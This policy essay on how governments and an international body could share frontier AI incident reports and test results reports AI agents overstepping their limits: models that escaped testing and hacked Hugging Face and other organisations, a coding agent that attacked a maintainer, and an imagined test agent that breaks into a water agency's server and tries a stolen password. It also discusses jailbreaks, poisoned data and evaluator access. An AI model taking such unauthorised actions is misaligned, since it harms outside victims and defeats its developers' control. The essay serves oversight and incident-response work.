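The bill would also do little for an international body. Its sponsors present it mainly as a defence against foreign adversaries, especially those that train cheaper models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). China would be an obvious target of the sharing, so the same arrangement is unlikely to include it as a member. The bill also could not protect a company from European competition law. Its progress is uncertain too. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried to attach the exemption to annual defence legislation, while a source told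 Bloomberg that the legislation already included it.

### What governments fear, and why numbers matter

Governments hold data back for partly different reasons than companies do. Details of an advanced model may help a rival state's developers catch up faster, and misuse becomes more likely if criminals get hold of them. Thurnherr points out that even the methods used to test a model can be dangerous, because testers have to find ways of drawing out its harmful abilities, and others could copy those methods. A detailed report of a cyberattack on a developer could show other attackers the developer's weak points.

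Governments also hold data back to protect their relationships with companies, because most AI security institutes depend on companies' cooperation. If an institute shares a company's secrets too widely, the company may give it less next time, and the institute may not know what to ask for. Thurnherr therefore proposes that the British and American institutes share pre-release test results only after a model is released, if at all, and otherwise consider sharing them with individual trusted allies. But these results would give other governments the most time to prepare.

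All these risks grow with the number of recipients. Suppose that each of n members has the same probability q of leaking a document within a year, and that they leak independently. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − q, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, the results are:

| Members that receive the document | Chance of at least one leak |
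|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 193 (the membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention) | 85.6% |

The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure for AI data. Keeping a document for longer raises the risk of a leak in the same way as sharing it with more members. If ten members hold a document for five years, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it per year, the chance of a leak is again 39.5%.

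Independence means that a leak by one member doesn't change the chance of a leak by another. In practice, members may use the same software or face the same hackers, so several could leak together. For a given q, the chance of at least one leak would then be lower than the formula gives. If all the members always leaked together, it would be 1%, however many there were.

Two other simplifications make the formula underestimate the risk of a leak. It leaves out leaks from the body's own files, which would attract the best hackers. If the body had a 5% chance of a leak, the total for ten members would rise from 9.6% to 14.1%. The formula also treats all members as equally careful. If nine members had a 1% chance of leaking and the tenth had a 20% chance, the total would be 26.9%. One careless member can therefore add more risk than a dozen careful ones, and a government that joined to pass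 documents to its own AI companies would make a leak almost certain.

The risk depends on how many members receive each document, not on how many the body has. A body with fifty members could send its most sensitive reports to three of them and keep the risk near 3%. The other 47 would not see those reports, and they may include the countries that most need a warning because they have no institute of their own. Sorting data by sensitivity can reduce this problem, since many reports contain a warning that is safe to circulate and details that are not.

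An international body would need a rule for when to disclose unpatched weaknesses. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details only after a set period or once there is a fix. The body could do the same, but some flaws in AI models have no quick fix, and a jailbreak may keep working in some form for months. The body would then have to decide how long to withhold the details while other users keep running the flawed system.

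### Secrecy rules and immunities

The body's staff would see more confidential information than any single member, so their duty of secrecy has to be enforceable. Other fields rely on signed agreements, limits on who can open which file, and discipline or prosecution for leaks. These measures deter careless leaks better than leaks by staff who believe they are right to disclose, as the Douma leak at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons showed. Member governments also need to accept matching duties in the founding agreement, because information the staff protect could still leak from a ministry.

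Treaties and national laws usually make an international organisation's archives inviolable, so police can't search them and courts can't order the organisation to produce its files. Companies and most national agencies can't offer this protection. The United Nations has had it since 1946, and a 1945 American law lets the president extend it to other organisations. If OpenAI sent a report to a body with this status, a plaintiff suing OpenAI in California could not get the report from the body's archive.

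An international organisation's immunity protects only the information it holds. A plaintiff suing OpenAI could still demand the company's own copy, and a government's copy would fall under that government's law. Immunity therefore works best together with a liability safe harbour for the company. Companies may also worry about immunity because it generally prevents them from suing the organisation if it leaks their secrets. The founding agreement could address this by creating a compensation fund or an arbitration panel, which developers would probably value more than another promise of confidentiality.

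### How the Frontier Model Forum does it

The agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 is the best working example of these guarantees in AI. The six member companies share only information that fits one of three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as follows:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
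- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, such as likely attackers and their methods
- capabilities of concern, such as skills that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action by a model

Incidents are not one of the categories. If an agent broke out of its test environment, a member could report it as evidence of a flaw or of worrying autonomy, but a failure that involved neither would not clearly qualify. The Forum chose a narrow scope so that the information would go to the teams who could act on it.

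Members may use the information they receive for nine purposes. Most are defensive: detecting threats, planning for incidents, improving safeguards, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. Members may also use it for evaluations, safety research and internal safety policies. If Microsoft shared a new jailbreak, for example, Google DeepMind could add it to its own tests and train a filter to block it.

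The ninth purpose, the safe development of models, is harder to police. It lets members use shared information to create artificial training data that closes known safety gaps. The information then becomes part of the product, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the model had become only safer or also more useful. The agreement probably works partly because each member needs the others' warnings and would lose access to them if it cheated.

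To protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, the Forum built legal and technical arrangements around the agreement. It reports improvements at member firms and says the sharing has helped produce practical resources for dealing with misuse. Outsiders cannot verify this, but the agreement has survived more than a year of intense competition, and it did not need a full exemption from competition law to begin. Its clearest gap is membership. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-ups or smaller companies belong.

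The Forum plans to bring in more developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. Sharing with governments will be harder. Six companies can promise each other to use a jailbreak only for defence, and each can sue or exclude a member that breaks the promise. A government can make a similar promise, but its prosecutors may have a legal duty to act on evidence of a crime, its courts may order disclosure, and its intelligence services may be interested in a working jailbreak. A contract can't override these duties and powers, so governments would have to change their laws or limit which agencies could see the information.

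### Two stricter designs

OpenAI and Anthropic considered a deal under which each would test the other's commercially available models through an API, the interface that software developers use, and neither would keep the data it obtained (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*).

Reports conflict on what happened to the deal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, the original report, says the companies came close to an agreement before the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Rai described the talks as still going on in September. Ehsan, relying on a summary of the coverage, writes that the companies reached the contract stage, then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. The original report is the strongest of the three sources, so the companies most likely came close but did not sign.

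The ban on keeping data makes sense given the history between OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026). Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing products. It said OpenAI would keep some access for safety evaluation, so the two companies treated safety testing as a special case even when relations were poor. A tester could also collect a model's answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation, and deleting the data removes that training material.

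An international body that deleted every report after reading it could not spot recurring problems. A tester that had deleted its data also could not easily defend its findings if the developer disputed them. Deletion suits a one-off test between rivals, but a clearing house has to keep at least a summary of each report.

A third design comes from a draft treaty published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. The treaty would set up an international superintelligence agency with far more power than a clearing house, including the power to require tests. Under Article XIII, the agency could tell member states which tests it has run and summarize the results. Members could access models they had not trained only if the owner agreed. A note to the article quotes the IAEA's secrecy rule for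 staff.

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Cross-testing terms | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | Six companies | The rival that runs the test | Agency staff; member states may get summaries |
| Permitted use | Nine safety and security purposes | Finding vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour | Reviewing the treaty's limits on AI |
| Keeping the data | Allowed for the permitted uses | Forbidden | No set limit |
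| Wider disclosure | No public emergency rule | No reported emergency rule | The director-general may disclose details to reduce the risk of human extinction |
| Status | In use since March 2025 | Apparently never signed | Proposal |

The treaty's emergency clause is the most interesting part for a less ambitious body because it settles in advance who can break confidentiality and why, rather than leaving the decision to the company or state that supplied the information. But the threshold is odd, because the director-general needs only to judge that disclosure "may be necessary", while the danger must be human extinction. An AI agent that was damaging hospital systems in several countries might not qualify. A body that handled ordinary incidents would need a lower threshold of harm and probably a stricter standard of evidence.

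### Does secrecy protect the wrong people?

Guarantees that persuade companies to share information can also help them hide it from the public. A developer could report a serious failure to a confidential forum, say publicly that it had informed the proper authorities, and never tell its customers what went wrong. The arrangement might also favor large companies over small ones. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other's models without making them much safer, a concern similar to Ferguson's about competitive moats.

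The dispute over outside evaluators shows this problem in practice. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI took a similar position. But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

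METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents broke into Hugging Face, but ended up spending six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two groups said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had tried not to deter other developers from inviting evaluators in, and that this had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Staff at an international body would feel the same pressure whenever they wrote about a company whose cooperation they needed.

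The usual reply is that mandatory reporting can run alongside confidential sharing. This works only if the duty to report depends on the event, regardless of where the company has sent its documents. If someone stole a Californian developer's model weights and a person died as a result, the developer would have to tell the state within 15 days, whether or not it had already told an international body. The body's copy of the report could stay confidential, but the company could not use that to justify withholding the facts from the regulator. This is compatible with the Frontier Model Forum's warning that sharing should not trigger new reporting duties, because the duty would exist even if the company had shared nothing.

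This reply is convincing where reporting laws are strong. Elsewhere, or in a case like Anthropic's visa applications, the confidential report might be the only one any authority received, but that would still be better than no report.

Mandatory reporting helps regulators more than it helps the public, because the reports are usually confidential. An international body could reduce this problem by regularly publishing figures and lessons from the reports, stating when it has redacted something important, and setting a date after which old reports become public. Releasing old reports would do companies little harm, since most details about a model lose their commercial value within a few years.

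### The European test

Companies have a recent reason to fear that disclosure leads to penalties. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then announced that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Officials quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) said both companies had told the European Commission before the public knew. IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查* reports that by October the Commission's AI Office had decided these voluntary accounts did not adequately explain how serious the incidents were, and had sent both companies formal requests for information.

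On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or found that either company had broken the law. If it finds a breach, it can fine them up to 3% of annual sales.

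The companies probably wouldn't have been better off keeping quiet. The incidents had outside victims, who might have found out and complained. Both companies had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so silence could itself have been a breach. And the Commission seems interested in whether they properly assessed the risks of their own tests, not in their decision to report what happened.

The law is also unsettled. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Under that reading, the same mistake can be exempt or punishable depending on where the model ends up, so a company deciding whether to report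 a near miss will find it hard to judge its legal position.

Even if an international body had no enforcement role, its members could still open cases against companies based on information those companies had supplied. The European Commission, for example, belongs to the Network and would presumably join a new body too, and its AI Office enforces the AI Act. Members would therefore have to promise not to use what they received through the body as evidence against the company that supplied it. They could still build a case from other sources, as American plaintiffs can under the 2022 cyber law.

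The Commission could also reward companies for coming forward, as it already does in cartel cases, where the first company to confess can avoid a fine entirely. A similar policy for AI incidents might reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and completely, and increase them for companies that conceal incidents. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, other developers will look closely at whether the company's early briefings reduced its fine.

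A promise of this kind would cover little of what the AI Act requires companies to report, because the Commission receives those reports directly. It would matter more for near misses, early test results and warnings about shared flaws, which companies can often legally withhold.

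## What should be reported, in what form, and to whom?

Even if legal guarantees make companies willing to share, the members of an international body would still have to agree on which events to report, what a report should contain and who may read it. Researchers and officials have made detailed proposals on all three, but wrote the main ones before the incidents of summer 2026.

### A common record for incidents

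The OECD has the most developed format. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria, which work like the fields of a form. They took 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI incident monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these sources, then added 19 to fill gaps, such as who is submitting the report.

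| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; countries; system name and version; developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone misused the system |
| People and planet | None | Groups affected; effects on human rights; AI principles involved |
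| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data | None | Any link to the training data |
| Model | None | Any link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task | None | What the system was doing; its highest level of autonomy |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

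The short mandatory list suits a form that anyone can fill in, since a member of the public who reports a harmful chatbot may not know which version it was. But the list is too lenient for developers. A company could complete all seven mandatory fields and still leave out the date, the country and the model's name, which are the facts a foreign government would need first. The framework lets authorities make more fields mandatory, so an international body could require these three fields from developers.

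The format works well for near misses because its severity scale includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The scale runs from "hazard" and "serious hazard" through "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster", so a developer could report a near miss and a disaster on the same form, and analysts could count them together.

It works less well for the most advanced models, because it has no separate field for several things that mattered in 2026:

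- when the developer discovered the event, as opposed to when it happened
- whether the model was on sale or still in internal testing
- which tools and permissions an agent had, and which safeguards were on
- whether the agent, or anyone else, still has access to the affected system
- who may see the report

A developer could put all this in the open text fields, but then nobody could easily sort or count it. California's form is much shorter but fills one of the gaps. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

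The OECD's policy database entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists the format as active and non-binding. The OECD planned to test the format by letting anyone submit reports to its incident monitor. It does not appear to have revised the 29 criteria since.

In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of a different scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which companies use to describe their safety practices. The OECD invites them to update their accounts every year, and more than 50 companies have pledged to take part, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). These accounts may help a government judge how careful a company is, but the government wouldn't learn from them that an agent had entered one of its servers.

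### What makes a test result usable abroad?

Evaluation results need their own record. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers document their safety tests together with the code and data. This would let a recipient rerun the tests, but circulating detailed test methods widely is risky, and most members need only enough detail to interpret the scores.

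Suppose an institute reports that a model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks. Another institute can't tell whether that is alarming without knowing the following:

| Item | What the record should state | How it changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether the public can use it | Further training can change what a model does |
| Tools and prompts | Access to the internet or other software, time limits, and how testers instructed the model | A model may fail without tools and succeed with them |
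| Attempts | Tries per task, and whether one success was enough | More tries give a higher score |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off | A refusal can look like an inability |
| Uncertainty | The number of tasks and a range around the score | A small test can be far off by chance |

The number of tries a model gets can greatly change its score. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try has a 40% chance of solving the task within ten tries and a 92% chance within 50. Two institutes could therefore correctly report 5% and 92% for the same model on the same task, if one allowed a single try and the other allowed 50.

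The range around a score depends mostly on how many tasks the testers used. If a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, its score is 30%, with a 95% range of about 16% to 44%. If it solves 120 of 400, the score is the same, but the range narrows to roughly 26% to 34%.

A score of zero needs particular care, because governments may read it as proof of safety. If a model fails a dangerous task 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 10%. At that rate, someone who tried 20 times would have a close to 90% chance of succeeding at least once. "No successes in 30 attempts" is therefore much more informative than "the model cannot do this".

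It matters whether a model's safeguards were on during a test. A government worried about terrorists using a public chatbot needs results from tests with the safeguards on, which estimate what an ordinary user could get the model to do. If it is worried about stolen weights, it needs results from tests with the safeguards off, which estimate what a thief could do after removing them.

The Network has begun to agree on how to run such tests. In February 2026, after meeting in San Diego the previous December, its members published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST calls the consensus preliminary. It also lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one purpose of American participation, which may make it harder to offer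 China a format from this source.

### Which incidents should cross a border?

If members reported everything, the body would drown in minor complaints. The most careful attempt at a filter is the set of eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues released in April 2026. They listed 27 features that might matter, taken from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields. They kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and looked workable with the information likely to be available. An assessor applies the criteria in order:

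1. Did AI help cause the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, for instance for military use?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
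5. Did it cause a recognised kind of harm, and does the harm reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a flaw that other systems or countries share?

The team then worked through ten cases, asking at each step what an assessor could have known at the time. They also varied the details, such as how many countries an incident affected, to see when the answer would change.

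| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda sites that contaminated chatbots' training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
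| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage case. The Moltbook case shows the value of the near-miss criterion. Researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in to other services. Little harm had followed, but an attacker could have found the same tokens.

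The three discarded cases seem to have been excluded for reasons other than severity. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, the targeting systems fell under a military exclusion, and in the shooting case AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause. The causation criterion therefore has a lot of influence over which cases are kept, and it is applied when investigators know least. A clearing house could soften it by keeping a case as a provisional alert when AI's role is uncertain but the case could be very serious.

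The severity results are also less clear than the table suggests. The team says the deepfake and psychological-harm cases escalated because their combined harm was severe enough, but also reports that neither reached level 4 in any single category on the scale it used. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. So two of the five escalations seem to have relied on the assessors' judgment that the scale understated the harm.

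The walkthrough can't show how often the criteria would misclassify incidents. The team chose the ten cases to cover different risks, so the five escalations don't mean that half of real incidents would qualify. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, five escalations would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Estimating the false-alarm rate would require many ordinary incidents, and estimating the miss rate would require a set of serious incidents that other experts had identified independently. The team also applied its own criteria, and it acknowledges that other assessors might reach different answers.

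### Four ways to miss an incident

Comparing the criteria with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, Gomez and colleagues found four patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents.

Most of the legal triggers for reporting apply only after harm has occurred. Developers rarely see harm outside their own systems, so confirmation may come too late to prevent more of it.

The team's account of SB 53 contains a mistake, and correcting it strengthens their argument. They write that stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if death, bodily injury or property damage follows. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The duty to report uses a separate definition, which covers only death and bodily injury. If criminals used stolen weights to commit $200 million of fraud without hurting anyone, the theft would not qualify under that clause, and the loss would be well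 below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk.

Reporting rules that judge each event alone can miss serious harm from many small events, such as a million deepfakes that may each look minor. SB 53 ties its catastrophic thresholds to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding events together. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

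An international body could fix much of this itself, because it would see reports from several developers and countries. But it would miss some patterns if it relied only on companies. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* says that the Russian influence campaign left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light through intelligence work and journalism. The body should therefore also accept reports from governments and outside researchers.

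A reporting threshold works badly if nobody can apply it quickly. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, for example, includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, a developer would have to work out which laws are relevant, what breaches each one and what a breach would look like in its data, which may take a company lawyer weeks.

SB 53's numerical thresholds are easier to apply but leave out moderate harm. The team gives the example of a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users. The gap is a little narrower than they imply, because the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion apply only to catastrophic risks, and a single bodily injury is enough to require a report if the developer has lost control of a model. But their example would still not have to be reported, since psychological harm is not bodily injury.

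The financial rules are a better model. They set several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption, effects in two EU countries or €100,000 in losses, and staff can check most of these within a day.

Incident reports describe events, but some harm has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI's data suggested that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this counted as an incident, there would be one every week, and the alerts would soon become meaningless.

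The team proposes reporting changes in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. If the share rose from 0.07% to 0.10% and the number of users stayed the same, more than 200,000 additional people would be affected, and that increase should trigger a report. Companies would need common definitions for this to work. Anthropic has measured how often conversations with Claude could seriously disempower the user, which overlaps with OpenAI's measure but isn't the same. Until the two companies agree on definitions, nobody can compare their figures, and each company decides for itself what rate is normal.

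Companies can set lower reporting thresholds for themselves. Under the policy OpenAI adopted in September 2026, an incident need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern to qualify for disclosure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The policy covers every stage from development to public use. This avoids waiting for harm, but OpenAI still chooses what to disclose.

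Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. The public could therefore wait longest to hear about incidents that affected outsiders, although OpenAI may tell a victim before it publishes anything. OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

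### Who should receive what?

Thurnherr offers the clearest scheme for deciding what to share with other governments. Under it, the British and American institutes should share useful information with the whole Network if it is neither sensitive nor proprietary and a leak could neither advance AI capabilities nor endanger national security. If the information fails either test, they should withhold it, though they might share it with a trusted ally. They should decide anything else case by case.

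| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Share by default ("No Brainers") | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of AI incidents |
| Decide case by case ("Gray Area") | Early safety research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; results of tests run after release; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out |
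| Keep back ("High Trust") | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; results of pre-release tests before the model is out; access to unreleased models; weights and other proprietary information |

In 2026, foreign governments wanted much of what the scheme would withhold. Singapore asked for immediate details of incidents, and Britain wanted access to unreleased models. The scheme would have given them definitions of an incident and standards for testing. These are useful, but Australia would not have learned about its Medicare portal from them.

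The incident reports in Thurnherr's top tier concern attacks on AI companies, and it makes sense to restrict those. The scheme has no category for reports of a company's model attacking someone else, but its questions would probably put such a report in the top tier too, because it might describe an unreleased model and an unpatched flaw.

Both questions concern only the risks of sharing. They ignore how much the recipient needs the information and whether the recipient is already being harmed. A better scheme would also ask whether the recipient can use the information to stop or limit damage. If so, the developer or institute should send at least the part that makes this possible. Thurnherr allows for this by suggesting that less detailed incident reports could be shared more widely and that future work should split the categories more finely. Sorting the individual fields of a report would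 be better still. The address of a hacked server and the instructions given to the agent may appear in the same document, but only the address is urgent for the server's owner.

Kolt and colleagues would give different recipients different information. Only governments would receive details of how companies build and deploy their models. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. A developer would get other companies' information only if it contributed its own, which discourages free-riding. An international body could apply that rule to companies, but applying it to governments would exclude countries that have little to contribute because they have no advanced developers.

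The team also suggests that a government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand the technical material, act on it and remain impartial. Few agencies will be good at all of these. A cybersecurity agency might be the best recipient for a report about an AI agent that hacks, and a health agency for one about a biological risk. Each member's contact point could pass reports on to the right office.

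Neither scheme lists the victim as a recipient. This is a serious omission, since the organisation whose server an agent has entered can usually limit the damage fastest.

### One breach, reported in stages

An imaginary case shows how these rules could work together. A developer is testing an agent that has to compile rainfall records. At 09:00 on a Monday, an alarm shows that the agent has used a flaw in a foreign water agency's server to read internal files. By noon, engineers have stopped the agent and found in its logs that it opened at least 12 files. One seems to contain a password, and the engineers don't yet know whether the agent used it.

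Nobody has been hurt, so SB 53 would not require a report. Under the eight criteria, the result depends on whether "loss of control" includes an agent that engineers stopped within three hours. If it does, the case is an escalation. If not, it should still produce an alert, because other agencies probably run the same software.

| When | Who receives it | What they get | What they don't get |
|---|---|---|---|
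| Within hours | The water agency and its country's contact point | Time of the breach, server address, files opened, possible password leak, what the developer has stopped, what it doesn't know, an engineer's phone number | An explanation of why the agent did it |
| Within days | Member governments, through the international body | Type of software, traces to look for in logs, provisional severity, available fixes, whether the model is public | The agency's name, unless it agrees; working attack code; contents of the files |
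| After a fix, perhaps weeks later | The public | What happened, the harm, the likely cause, what the developer changed, and a note of any important redactions | Details that could still help an attacker; trade secrets |

The developer's first notice should contain whatever the agency can act on, so that the agency can change the password, take the server offline and save its own logs before the system overwrites them. The developer should state in the subject line that an AI agent has entered the agency's system, because Australian officials mistook OpenAI's email for a routine report of a software flaw. The developer should also label each statement in the notice as confirmed, probable or unknown.

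On Wednesday, the developer finishes a fuller search. The agent in fact opened 31 files, and it tried the password on a second server but failed to log in. The developer sends the agency a correction that marks what has changed, so the agency knows to check the second server. Waiting for the complete account would have left the password usable for two more days.

The alert to member governments goes out on Thursday. It doesn't need to identify the victim, and the victim shouldn't be able to block it, because software in other countries may have the same flaw. If no fix exists, the alert can recommend a temporary measure, such as disabling one feature of the software, without explaining how the agent got in. The body can add the developer's report to its records in the OECD format and check whether it resembles earlier ones.

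Developers often say they need time to make sure a warning is correct. How sure they need to be depends on what a false alarm costs and how much damage an early warning would prevent. Suppose p is the probability that the suspected breach is real, D is the damage that early notice would prevent, and C is what the recipient would spend responding to a false alarm. Sending the notice is worthwhile for the recipient if pD is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

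p > C / (C + D)

If an early warning would prevent $1 million of damage and a false alarm would cost $20,000, the recipient would want to know about any breach that was at least 2% likely. A developer might wait far too long, until it was 90% sure, because it also has to consider its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit, which the recipient doesn't.

However, the formula applies to one warning at a time. If developers sent every warning with a 2% chance of being right, about 49 out of 50 would be false, and agencies would soon stop reading them. A body should therefore set the reporting threshold considerably higher than 2%, but well below certainty.

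Staged reports make this trade-off much easier, because the developer can quickly send the few facts that the victim needs and take longer to analyze the cause. Staging also makes mistakes less harmful, as long as everyone expects corrections. California already lets developers amend their reports. SB 53 also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An international body could extend this principle to early notices.

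Reporting in stages has drawbacks. People tend to remember the first version of a story, so an early report of "no sign of stolen data" can do lasting harm if it turns out to be wrong. The developer should write "not yet known" unless it has checked. Each stage also creates another document that could leak or be used in court. And a developer could send a vague first notice on time and then never finish the analysis, so the later reports need deadlines too.

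The public account is the easiest to postpone, and companies and governments may disagree about what it should contain. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that decision-makers decide in advance what evidence they will publish and what they will withhold. An international body could write this into its rules, so that nobody has to negotiate it during an incident.

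The developer would keep the model's weights, its training details, the agent's full instructions and the complete transcripts of the agent's actions private. The water agency might reasonably ask to see the part of the transcript about its own server. The developer should have a duty to preserve the rest, because the summaries it sends out are only as reliable as its own reading of these records.

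## Can members learn from data they are not allowed to see?

A developer can let others learn something from its transcripts, incident counts and model weights while keeping them private. Statisticians and cryptographers have found several ways to release an answer without releasing the data behind it, and AI developers have tried a few of them with AI security institutes and outside evaluators. Members of an international body that used these methods would depend less on legal promises of confidentiality, but they would still have to trust somebody.

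| Method | What stays hidden | From whom | What members must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Who filed the report | Readers | That nobody can guess |
| Adding noise | One firm's effect on a published figure | Readers | The body that holds the true figures |
| Computing on split data | Each firm's own figure | Everyone else, including the body | That firms enter true numbers and don't collude |
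| Hash commitment | A report, until its author reveals it | Everyone else | That the report was true in the first place |
| Secure enclave | The model and the test questions | The other side | The chip maker and whoever runs the machine |
| Visiting evaluators | Everything except the agreed findings | Other members and the public | The visitors, and the developer's choice of records |

### Removing names

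The simplest method is to delete the developer's name before passing a report on, but only about six companies could have filed a report about one of the most advanced models. A reader guessing at random would be right about one time in six, and a rival, which can rule itself out, about one time in five.

Other details in the report quickly improve a reader's odds of guessing the developer. If it mentions that an agent was browsing live websites, and only three of the six companies were running such tests that month, the reader can rule out the other three. If it adds that the developer then suspended its agents for two days, and only one of the remaining companies had customers who noticed an interruption, the reader can identify the developer.

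A clearing house could delete details from a report until it fitted at least three firms. Statisticians call this k-anonymity, here with k = 3. But the details that distinguish one developer from another, such as the agent's tools and the safeguards that failed, are often what other developers need. Firms that fitted the report but had nothing to do with the incident would also come under suspicion.

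Totals can also reveal a single firm's figures. If a body publishes one table showing that six developers had 14 incidents in total, and another showing that five of them had nine, anyone can subtract to find that the sixth had five.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing figures so that readers can't work out much about any one contributor. Whoever holds the data adds a random amount, called noise, to each figure before releasing it. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ only in what one firm reported. A publishing method M meets the standard at level ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results:

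Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one firm's report can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a particular firm had had an incident could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result, provided that the firms' incidents are unrelated.

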